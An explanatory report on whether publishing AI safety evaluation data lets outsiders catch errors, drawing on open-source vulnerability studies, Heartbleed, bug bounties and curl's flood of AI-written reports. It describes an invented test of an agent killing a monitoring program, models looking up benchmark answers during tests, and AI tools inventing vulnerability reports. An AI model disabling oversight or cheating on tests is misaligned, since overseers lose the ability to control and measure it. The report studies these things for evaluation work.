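# Does opening AI safety evaluation data to outsiders catch errors?

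## What is released and what counts as a caught error

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous or tends to do it. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent groups run others. Evaluators usually publish only a score and a sentence about what it means. Some also publish the material behind the score, such as the test questions, the logs of what the model did and the program that marked the results. The hope is that outsiders will then find mistakes that the evaluator missed. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models.

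### One test from start to finish

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether an AI agent will switch off software that watches it. (An agent is an AI model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.) The team writes ten tasks. In the instructions for one task, the team tells the agent that the nightly backup keeps failing and that it should get the backup to finish. The test environment is a simulated server where a monitoring program has locked a file the backup needs. The agent can ask an administrator to release the file, or it can kill the monitor.

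The agent attempts each task 20 times, for a total of 200 runs. Each run produces a transcript, the full log of the instructions, the model's output, its tool calls and their results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

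A grader, which can be a program, a person or an AI model, then decides whether each run showed the behaviour. A program could check whether the monitor is still running, but this team also needs to know whether the agent had permission to turn it off. The team therefore uses an AI judge, a language model that reads each transcript and applies written criteria. The judge marks 24 of the 200 runs as showing the behaviour, a score of 12%, and the team publishes the claim that the model "disables human oversight in 12% of cases".

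### Five places where an error can sit

That claim can go wrong at five points, and each calls for different material to expose it.

| Where the error sits | How it could spoil the invented test | What an outsider needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Task or official answer | The instructions let the agent stop any process that blocks the backup, so killing the monitor broke no rule | The questions and official answers |
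| Test environment | Messages to the administrator never arrive, so the agent cannot get permission | Transcripts, or the code and the means to rerun the test |
| Grader | The judge counts runs in which the agent considered killing the monitor and left it alone | The grader's criteria and decisions, with the transcripts |
| Statistics | Most of the 24 cases come from two of the ten tasks, and the team treats all 200 runs as independent | The score of every run, sorted by task |
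| Interpretation | Ten tasks about blocked backups become a claim about human oversight in general | The questions and the published claim, and often the transcripts |

Faulty tasks can change a score substantially. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy, in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They judged 25 tasks faulty. Nine had an official answer that conflicted with the policy, which makes them label errors, meaning test questions whose official answer is wrong or indefensible. Eight more had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the team removed all 25, the average rate at which 13 agents solved a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

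The team had first used scores to find suspect tasks, starting with those that almost every agent failed and that the more capable agents failed more often. Anthropic has a similar rule of thumb, that a task with zero successes in many attempts is usually broken. But to find out what was wrong, the team had to read the policy, the answers and the transcripts. In a test of dangerous tendencies, scores may not even help identify suspect tasks. If no run ends with a dead monitor, the task may be broken or the model may be well behaved.

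Environment faults are harder to see from outside because the question and the grader can both be correct. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string. It found that agents had discovered one of the strings in a configuration file accidentally left accessible to them. The string was correct, so the grader accepted it, and only the transcript showed where it came from. Environment faults can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at the AI laboratory Transluce who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Someone reading the transcripts might have noticed the error messages, but measuring the effect of the missing packages required rerunning the test.

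Automatic graders often check a proxy for what the evaluator cares about. CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit a particular known software flaw, and the grader looks for the resulting effect on a target server. CAISI found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had flooded one server with random data until it stopped responding. The grader recorded a success, though the agent had not exploited the flaw. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did not need transcripts for the best-known finding in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A trivial agent that returns nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because some tasks are impossible by design and the benchmark accepted an empty response as a correct refusal. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a task design fault, but it could as fairly be called a grading fault, and an outsider who can see both the tasks and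 the grader need not decide which it is. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults in the tasks and seven had faults in the grading.

Outsiders need the least material to catch statistical errors. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED (Innovation, Science and Economic Development), gives a simple example. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct may be no better. In the invented test, 24 cases in 200 runs is a rate of 12%, with an interval of roughly 8% to 17% if the runs are independent. If 20 of the 24 cases come from two tasks, the runs are not independent, and the 12% depends heavily on which ten tasks the team happened to write. The headline figure doesn't show this, but anyone with the 200 individual scores can find it in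 a few minutes by doing a reanalysis, which is a fresh calculation from the original data with the same method or a different one.

Errors of interpretation are the hardest to settle, because a claim about the data can be wrong even when the data are sound. These errors concern construct validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as whether an evaluation measures the concept it purports to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give an example from the τ-Bench tasks that remained after their check. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often. Concluding from the scores that the two models were equally fit for customer service would have been a serious error.

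### From release to correction

An error in published data is corrected only if someone examines the data, notices the error, reports it and is believed, and the evaluator then changes the result. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time when the previous ones have, about a third of errors are corrected.

Reading evaluation transcripts takes a lot of work. One exercise in the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. Reporting a problem can also carry personal risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described researchers who feared that they would lose their accounts or be sued if they tested a company's model or published what they found. This risk mainly affects people who must rerun a test on the company's model to prove a point, rather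 than those who only read published files.

People who report a fault also find it hard to be believed, partly because careful people disagree about what a fault is. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 τ-Bench tasks as Kirgis and colleagues, and the two groups disagreed on nine of them.

An error should count as caught when an outside reviewer (a person or group checking an evaluation they did not produce) reports a fault and the fault proves to be real. If the fault proves not to be real, the report is a false alarm. A reanalysis that reaches a different number by another defensible method is neither a caught error nor a false alarm, unless it exposes a mistake in the first calculation. Whether the evaluator changed the result in response to a report should be recorded separately, because the published claim stays the same if nobody acts on a correct report.

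### The case for many reviewers

Suppose that each reviewer has a chance *p* of spotting a given error. Each then misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance that at least one reviewer catches the error is 63%, and with 300 reviewers it is 95%. A large group can therefore be a strong check even if each member would probably miss the error, and an evaluator that publishes everything can hope for more reviewers than it could hire.

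The formula is right, but it is easy to use the wrong value for *n*, which is the number of people who examine the part that contains the error. If a thousand people download a dataset and three of them read the transcripts, *n* for an environment fault is three and the chance of catching it is 3%. If nobody reads the transcripts, the chance is zero.

The other problem is that reviewers may not miss errors independently. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of spotting any given error in one half of the errors, and nobody can spot the other half, the average *p* is still 1%. But a hundred reviewers would then find 43% of the errors instead of 63%, and no number of reviewers would find more than half.

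Real reviewers do share blind spots of this sort. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. If the systems had missed errors independently, their individual rates imply that about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all eleven, but seven of the 100 did. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needed, such as the statement that all measures had been reported. Human readers of an AI evaluation may share fewer or more blind spots than these systems did. But missing material is a plausible weak point for them too, since no reader of the transcript can see an event that the logging software never recorded. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) similarly argues that if a simulated user distorts the conversations,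 even perfect agreement among graders about what they read is no evidence that the conversations were realistic.

### The missing denominator

A list of caught errors isn't enough to calculate a detection rate, which is the share of all errors that reviewers caught, because nobody has counted the errors still hidden. Ten caught errors could be ten out of eleven or ten out of a thousand. A long list may mean that the reviewers were good at finding errors, or only that the evaluation had many errors to find.

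Planting errors is one way around this, because the experimenter then knows the total. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, planted 90 errors in 15 papers to measure how many an AI checker found. To measure false alarms, it used a manual review of 316 problems that the checker had flagged in 60 real papers. Litvak's experiment had no such review, so it gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. Litvak also concedes that planted errors may not resemble accidental ones. This seems an important limitation, because if the planted errors are easier to find, the test will overstate how well every reviewer detects errors.

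The other way to estimate the total number of errors uses the overlap between two searches. If one team finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *m* are common to both, then the second team found *m*/*a* of the first team's errors. If it found the same share of all errors, the total is *ab*/*m*. On τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 tasks and the Amazon team flagged 24, with 20 in common. The estimate is 25 × 24 / 20 = 30 faulty tasks. The two teams flagged 29 between them, so about one should remain.

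That is probably too optimistic. If some faults are conspicuous and others obscure, both teams will find the conspicuous ones, the overlap will be large, and the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the problem in the calculation. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used a three-list version of the method to estimate how many agent actions were missing from incomplete logs, in simulations where the true number was known. Once two of the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third could not show, the 95% intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time, though they had barely widened.

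Even a known detection rate would not show how much releasing the data had helped, because insiders might have found the same errors. CAISI found the stray Cybench string and the flooded server by searching its own transcripts. If an outsider had reported either fault afterwards, the report would have added to the count of catches without telling CAISI anything new. To credit a catch to release, researchers need a dated record of what insiders already knew, or a comparison with similar evaluations whose data stayed closed.

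### Contamination and interested reviewers

The main drawback of release is contamination, a model's exposure to test questions or answers before the test. Published test material can end up in the training data of later models, and ISED warns that those models' scores then no longer predict how they will do in new situations. CAISI treats looking up answers during the test as a separate problem, classed here as an environment fault, but publication also makes that more likely. *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models searching for benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

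Evaluators can limit the damage by publishing less. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest. The evaluator can then compare a model's scores on the two sets, and a model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them. ISED notes that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the evaluator has to withhold a large share to gain much protection, which leaves outsiders less to check. The alternative to public release is restricted access, in which the evaluator shows the material only to selected outsiders, usually under an agreement. This also suits material that would help someone build a weapon or attack a network. However, it means that fewer people check the material, and the evaluator often chooses who they are.

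That choice matters because some outside reviewers are interested reviewers, meaning that they gain or lose depending on what the review finds. Examples include a competitor of the model's developer and a consultant who hopes the developer will hire them again. Longpre and colleagues point to the conflict of interest that arises when companies select their own evaluators, and ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

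A stake in the result also gives people a reason to check the data. In the invented test, a competitor has good reason to search the 176 unmarked runs for cases the judge missed, while the developer has good reason to search the 24 marked runs for cases the judge marked wrongly. Either party might be right about every error it reports. But if the judge erred in both directions and only one party checks, the corrected score can still be further from the truth than the original 12%.

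## Security flaws in open-source software

Programmers were publishing their work for strangers to check long before anyone evaluated AI models. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and its projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can work out when a flaw entered the code and when someone removed it. Most have studied vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to break into a system, crash it or steal data from it.

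### Raymond's claim

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case that openness exposes mistakes. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he tried to explain how Linus Torvalds and a loosely organized group of volunteers had built a reliable operating system, Linux. He wrote that if enough people try out a program and help to develop it, they will soon pin down "almost every problem", and at least one of them will find the solution easy to see. He shortened this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called it Linus's Law.

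The slogan changes "almost every" to "all". It also suggests people reading code, but Raymond was writing just as much about people running a program. He reasoned that each new user stresses the program in a slightly different way, which makes it more likely that someone has the right tools for a given bug. This works well for bugs that crash the program, because users can't miss them. But a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years in normal use, so someone has to look for it. Most errors in AI evaluations are similarly hard to notice, because a faulty grader still produces a believable percentage.

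Torvalds corrected one part of the claim, telling Raymond that the person who finds a problem is usually not the person who understands and fixes it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Later figures from GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, support him. GitHub reported that flaws could go undetected for up to four years. Once someone had identified a flaw, a fix typically followed in 4.4 weeks, according to ITPro's *GitHub: Open source vulnerabilities can go undetected for four years*.

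### How long vulnerabilities last

Ozment and Schechter made one of the first careful measurements in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and had audited the code before the study period began. They collected the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each one had entered. Of these, 87 were "foundational", meaning they were already present in the version the study started from.

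Half of those 87 flaws took at least 961 days (2.6 years) to be found. The true median is longer because Ozment and Schechter counted from the release of the first version they studied, even for flaws in older code, and could not include flaws that nobody had found by 2005.

Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models on the times between reports. The only one that fitted acceptably implied that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities by the end, which would put the total at about 129, with some 42 still undiscovered. But reports also become rarer when people search less. As Ozment and Schechter point out, vulnerability reports don't record how many people examined the software, how long they spent or how skilled they were. The estimate of 42 therefore depends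 on the assumption that the amount of searching stayed about the same.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and 263 vulnerabilities in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found a median lifetime of only 477 days, but that figure comes from using the latest possible date of entry when the evidence was unclear, whereas Ozment and Schechter used the earliest. The choice can change a flaw's estimated lifetime by years. To remove one flaw, OpenBSD's developers deleted a 64-line function in which 63 lines dated from release 6.2 and one from release 4.5, more than eight years earlier. Even using the latest dates, one vulnerability in ten lasted more than seven years.

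The largest study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), estimated lifetimes for more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, after checking its method against 1,171 whose origin was already known. The average lifetime was about four years, but it varied by project, from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL and nearly nine in the network tool Tcpdump.

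An exponential curve fitted most of these lifetimes well. On that curve, developers fix about 22% of the remaining vulnerabilities each year, regardless of their age, and about 9% of vulnerabilities last more than ten years. Both figures cover only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found.

One reason flaws last so long may be that they often develop over several changes to the code. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that it took at least four separate changes, on average, to create a flaw. A reviewer who checks each change as it arrives may see nothing wrong with any of them.

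### Open and closed code compared

The lifetimes of flaws in open code don't show on their own whether openness helps, because the same flaws might have lasted longer in closed code. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared eight open-source packages with nine closed ones that did similar jobs. Schryen found no significant difference in how severe the published vulnerabilities were, how they accumulated over time or how vendors patched them. He concluded that the particular vendor's policy mattered more than whether the code was open.

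This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Schryen compared only 17 packages. The median severity was 5.7 out of 10 for the open packages and 6.8 for the closed ones. In the median open package, 30% of vulnerabilities were highly severe and 18% remained unpatched, compared with 46% and 30% in the median closed package. All three comparisons favour open source. The two severity differences had p-values of 0.11 and 0.06, but in a sample this small a difference has to be large to reach significance at the usual threshold of 0.05. Schryen's data are compatible with either no difference or a fairly big one.

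His counts also depend on how hard people searched. Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 came out within a week of each other in October 2006. By early 2009, Firefox had 167 published vulnerabilities and Internet Explorer had 74. Firefox may have had more flaws, or more people may have looked for them and published what they found. Ranking the browsers by these counts would put Firefox behind Internet Explorer, even though Firefox's makers had left 34 of its known vulnerabilities unpatched and Microsoft had left 49.

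### Files with many developers

In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, files that many developers had changed were more likely to need a security fix. We would expect the opposite if having more people work on code made it safer. In *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), Meneely counted how many developers had changed each of 10,454 kernel files in the 16 months before a release, then checked which files later needed a security fix. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% did, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

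Meneely suggests that files changed by many developers may have more vulnerabilities because nobody in a large group gives a file enough attention. A simpler explanation is that these files have usually been changed more often, and every change could add a flaw. The vulnerable kernel files had received 14.2 changes on average, and the others 4.0. If each change had a 1% chance of introducing a vulnerability and the number of developers made no difference, a file with 14 changes would have a 13% chance of being vulnerable, and a file with four changes would have a 4% chance.

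Meneely's numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Among files with 33 or more changes, 36% were vulnerable, not far below the 44.4% for files with nine or more developers. Busy files also tend to be long, complicated and important, and attackers and security researchers have good reason to search important files harder. To isolate the effect of the number of people, a researcher would have to compare files with similar size, complexity and history. Meneely's count also doesn't match Raymond's claim, because it covers only the people who changed a file, while Raymond's "eyeballs" include anyone who might notice a problem.

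Chromium allows a better test because its developers keep records of who reviewed each change. In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size. This doesn't show that the extra reviewers did harm, because sensible developers ask more people to review their riskiest changes, and file size is a poor measure of risk.

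Another, more informative finding was that files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Projects probably assign such reviewers to riskier code, which should have produced the opposite result, so the experience probably did help.

### Who reports vulnerabilities

A small and unusual group of people report vulnerabilities in open-source software. In *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (2021), Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues identified 2,193 people and organisations that had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, the PHP programming language and Mozilla's programs, including Firefox. About 20% of these reporters made around 80% of the reports.

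Only 83 of the 2,193 reporters had reported a vulnerability in more than one of the four projects. Many of the most productive reporters also specialised in one kind of flaw. Of the 18 who had reported more than 20 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 13 concentrated on a single category, such as errors in managing memory. A project with hundreds of reporters may therefore have only a few who would recognise a particular kind of flaw.

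In Linux and Mozilla, roughly half of each year's reporters were reporting for the first time, and a project that relied only on its regular reporters would lose about a fifth of its reports. Only 35% of individual reporters had ever contributed code to any of the four projects. Some reporters worked for payment, but most reports in every project had no known link to a reward. These patterns make it hard to use a project's number of users or developers to guess how much checking it gets.

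### Heartbleed

Far more people use OpenSSL than read its code. Websites and many other services use it to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011, its developers accepted code for a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its length, and the second sends the message back.

The new code never compared a message's stated length with its real length. An attacker could send a single character and claim to have sent 64,000. The server would then return that character and thousands more from adjacent memory, which could include passwords or the secret key that protected the site.

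OpenSSL released the code to users in March 2012, and the flaw, known as Heartbleed, became public in April 2014. By then it had been in public code for about 27 months, including the time before the release. Neel Mehta of Google's security team and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish maker of security-testing tools, found it independently at almost the same time. Fixing it took little more than a check on the message's length, so the bug was shallow once someone had seen it.

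A large share of the world's secure websites depended on OpenSSL, yet the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. A member of the team reviewed the heartbeat code before accepting it but missed the error.

Jim Zemlin, the executive director of the Linux Foundation, defended Raymond's claim by arguing that "in these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking." Alexopoulos and colleagues quote him in their study of reporters. Dirk Hohndel of the software company VMware also said the claim still holds, in eSecurity Planet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* He blamed wider problems in software development that affect both open and closed code.

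OpenSSL's later history supports Zemlin. By the end of 2016, the number of changes per month had tripled, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Since vulnerabilities in OpenSSL last about seven years on average, many of the 91 were probably already there when Heartbleed became public. Nobody had found them earlier, likely in large part because few people had looked.

But if every missed flaw shows that too few people were looking, no flaw can count against the law. Raymond proposed a test: if the law were false, he argued, a system as complex as Linux should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That test is too easy to pass, since much of the web ran on code containing Heartbleed for two years without collapsing.

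Researchers could test the claim by counting readers before knowing what they found. They could then measure how much each extra reader raises the chance of catching a flaw, which is required for the *n*-reviewer formula. The Chromium study comes closest because it counted reviewers, but it compared those counts only with the vulnerabilities that review had missed. Calculating a catch rate also requires the number that review had caught.

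In his reply, Zemlin also concedes that release alone doesn't bring readers, which is the point that matters most to anyone deciding whether to publish.

### What AI models found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD that an attacker could use to crash a machine remotely. The flaw had been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and nearly all of the period that Shi and colleagues studied, but neither team could count it because nobody knew of it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem.

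In January 2026, OpenSSL's maintainers fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all found by an AI system built by the security company AISLE. Three of them dated from between 1998 and 2000, so both the small team of the early years and the much larger effort that followed Heartbleed had missed them.

These discoveries suggest that a lack of readers doesn't explain every missed flaw. OpenBSD's developers are known for auditing their code, and after 2014 security researchers had good reason to read OpenSSL. Probably some, but not all, of the old flaws were in code that nobody had examined closely. Competent people can read a faulty line and miss the fault, as OpenSSL's own reviewer did with the heartbeat code.

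The discoveries also mean that the published lifetimes are too short. A study done in 2020 could include only the flaws found by then, and the ones people had missed were often very old. It is hard to say how much too short the lifetimes are, because companies announce their most striking results, and a 27-year-old flaw is not typical of what the models find.

One case allows a rough estimate of the share of vulnerabilities an AI search finds. Dnsmasq is a small program that many home routers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified faulty code matching four of six vulnerabilities that dnsmasq's maintainers later fixed in a single release. If those six were a fair sample of dnsmasq's vulnerabilities, the search's detection rate would be about two thirds, but with only six cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 90%. The estimate would also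 be too high if the people who reported the six had used similar tools.

AI searches do have an advantage for research because the effort can be recorded. Anthropic said its search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. No comparable figure exists for how much people read OpenBSD's code over the previous 27 years. If AI companies also published the searches that found nothing, researchers could estimate how the number of discoveries grows with the number of runs. They would still have to allow for runs of the same model missing the same flaws.

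## Bug bounties

Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, so many software makers offer bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report genuine flaws in their products. The people who run bounties have to deal with every report that turns out to be wrong, so they know more than most people about false alarms.

### How a bounty works

The organisation first sets out which products people may test, which kinds of flaw qualify and roughly what each kind pays. Outsiders then search in their own time. Anyone who finds a flaw sends a private report explaining it and how to reproduce it, often through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties for many organisations.

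The organisation's staff then triage the reports, sorting real ones from worthless ones. They try to reproduce each flaw, check that it falls within the scope and decide how severe it is. More severe flaws usually earn more. If several people report the same flaw, usually only the first gets paid, and a report that fails triage earns nothing.

The duplicate rule gives people a reason to report quickly. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a proposal by Ozment, who co-wrote the OpenBSD study, to use the same incentive in an auction. The reward would start low and rise steadily. A researcher who found a flaw could wait for a higher reward, but would get nothing if someone else reported it first. If the reward reached $50,000 unclaimed, that would be some evidence that the remaining flaws were hard to find, provided enough capable people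 knew about the offer.

### The Chrome and Firefox programmes

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bug bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards, or roughly $1,160 per flaw, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190, or roughly $3,000 per flaw. Mozilla paid a fixed amount, while Google usually paid little but offered a few large prizes. Google got more than twice as many reports for its money, though differences between the browsers may explain some of that.

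Bounty hunters found 28% of the vulnerabilities that Google patched and listed in its security advisories over the period, and 24% of Mozilla's. These are shares of known flaws, so they aren't detection rates. They also don't show how many of the hunters' discoveries Google's and Mozilla's own staff would have made a few months later, or how many of the hunters would have reported the flaws without pay, as many people who report open-source flaws seem to do.

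Finifter and colleagues also compared the bounties with hiring. According to Network Computing, they put the average daily cost of rewards at $485 for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, against about $500 for one developer on a browser security team. To match the bounties, that developer would have had to find 167 vulnerabilities a year in Chrome or 63 a year in Firefox.

Bounties look cheap in this comparison partly because Google and Mozilla pay nothing to someone who searches for a month and finds no bugs. Most people who earned anything from either programme earned a single reward, and Finifter and colleagues found that bounty hunting typically didn't pay as well as a full-time job. Comparing rewards with a salary also leaves out the time that Google's and Mozilla's staff spent reading reports.

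### Why new participants matter

Maillart and colleagues studied how a researcher's prospects change with each successive bug they find in the same programme, using data on rewards paid by 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016.

The chance of someone reaching a *k*th find fell in proportion to *k*^−1.85, while the average total reward by that point rose in proportion to *k*^1.40. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore fell in proportion to *k*^−0.45.

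Between a researcher's fifth and tenth finds in one programme, the chance of a find falls to 28% of what it was, while the total reward grows to 2.6 times its earlier level, so the expected payoff drops by about 27%. When Maillart and colleagues counted a researcher's finds across all programmes, the chance fell much more slowly, and doubling the number of finds raised the expected payoff by about 14%. Hunters therefore have reason to find a few flaws in one programme and then move on to the next.

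Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each researcher has skills and habits that expose some flaws and not others. Once researchers have found the flaws that suit them, more effort or money produces few new finds. A newcomer with different habits may find flaws that the regulars would never notice. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise organisations to spend more on recruiting new people than on keeping the best existing ones.

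The data fit this explanation, but Maillart and colleagues had no record of how long anyone searched, so the data don't rule out another. People may stop reporting flaws because they have left for a new programme, even though they could have found more. In that case, paying them to stay might work as well as recruiting replacements. People do seem to leave for this reason. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing one.

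Programmes with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. This is surprising, because the *n*-reviewer formula implies that each extra reviewer of the same material should add less than the one before. The programmes were probably searching different material. Large companies have more software, so they have more flaws and attract more researchers. An organisation therefore can't use this figure to predict how much it would gain by doubling the number of people who search its own product.

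Participants also found bugs fastest just after launch. Across the 35 programmes, the typical rate of discovery fell in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, participants find about 40% as many bugs in the tenth week as in the first, and about 16% as many in the hundredth. An evaluator who offered a bounty on newly released data should probably expect the same early rush of reports and would need people ready to check them.

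### The curl project

curl is a free program and code library that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports in unusual detail.

curl's bounty started in 2019 and had drawn almost 600 reports by September 2025. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how a team of seven experienced maintainers handled them. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) Someone usually replied within an hour. Assessing a report then took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven. Only a small fraction of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

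In 2025, people began submitting large numbers of worthless reports written by AI. Stenberg analyzed one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October 2026. The report attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist, and its debugging output and crash details were invented. Anyone could produce such a report in minutes, but a maintainer had to check the code to be sure it was false.

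Stenberg tried several ways to stop them, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped somewhat. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

The same tools were also finding real flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg telling the Swedish news site etn.se that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. But he couldn't tell the good reports from the bad ones without reading them.

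### What happened after the payments stopped

curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026 without offering rewards, and the reports were suddenly much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share that proved to be vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about the level of 2024. By October he could write in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the worthless reports had practically gone.

Better AI models are a more plausible cause of the change than the end of the bounty. When Stenberg asked other open-source developers whether they had seen the same change, people from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and the programming language Python. Those projects are unlikely to have all stopped paying bounties at the same time. Losing the money may also have driven away some of curl's worst reporters.

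Ending the payments didn't reduce the number of reports. In May, Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, counted more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In a weekly update from October 24, 2026, he reported about ten a day. He also wrote that the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. Many were duplicates because several people had run the same tools on the same code, so a hundred people using one AI model provide fewer than a hundred independent reviews.

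The new reports mostly describe real problems, but they often exaggerate them. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl a list of 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the maintainers' verdict:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
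| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these had the facts backwards, and the suggested fix would have created the very vulnerability that the finding described.

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 40 were not vulnerabilities, a false-alarm rate of 89%. But 41 identified something that needed fixing, so the rate is 9% if any real fault counts as a correct finding. curl had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the 89% figure would have been lower a year earlier. The same ambiguity would arise with evaluation data. A reviewer might correctly report that two answers in a thousand are wrong, but mistakenly conclude that the published ranking of models is wrong too. A false-alarm rate for outside reviewers means little unless it is clear which of these two claims it covers.

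A finding labelled "confirmed" may still be wrong. In May, curl received a report produced with Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours checking them and accepted one. They judged another to be an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

By October, curl's maintainers could no longer keep up with the reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that people should post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone could help assess them. He expected each report to take as much work as before, but hoped more people would share the work. However, attackers can now see these flaws before curl has fixed them. Most errors in evaluation data don't create that risk, so an evaluator could more safely let outsiders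 help assess reports.

### When triage costs more than the errors

A bounty can lose money even if every reward goes to someone who found a real error. Suppose that an organisation receives 100 reports. Checking each one takes a day of staff time, which costs $500, the figure Finifter and colleagues used for a browser developer. Catching a real error is worth $5,000 to the organisation, and it pays a reward of $1,000 for each. The result depends on how many of the 100 reports are real:

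| Real errors | Value of catching them | Rewards | Triage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $150,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | +$70,000 |
| 15 | $75,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 | +$10,000 |
| 5 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |

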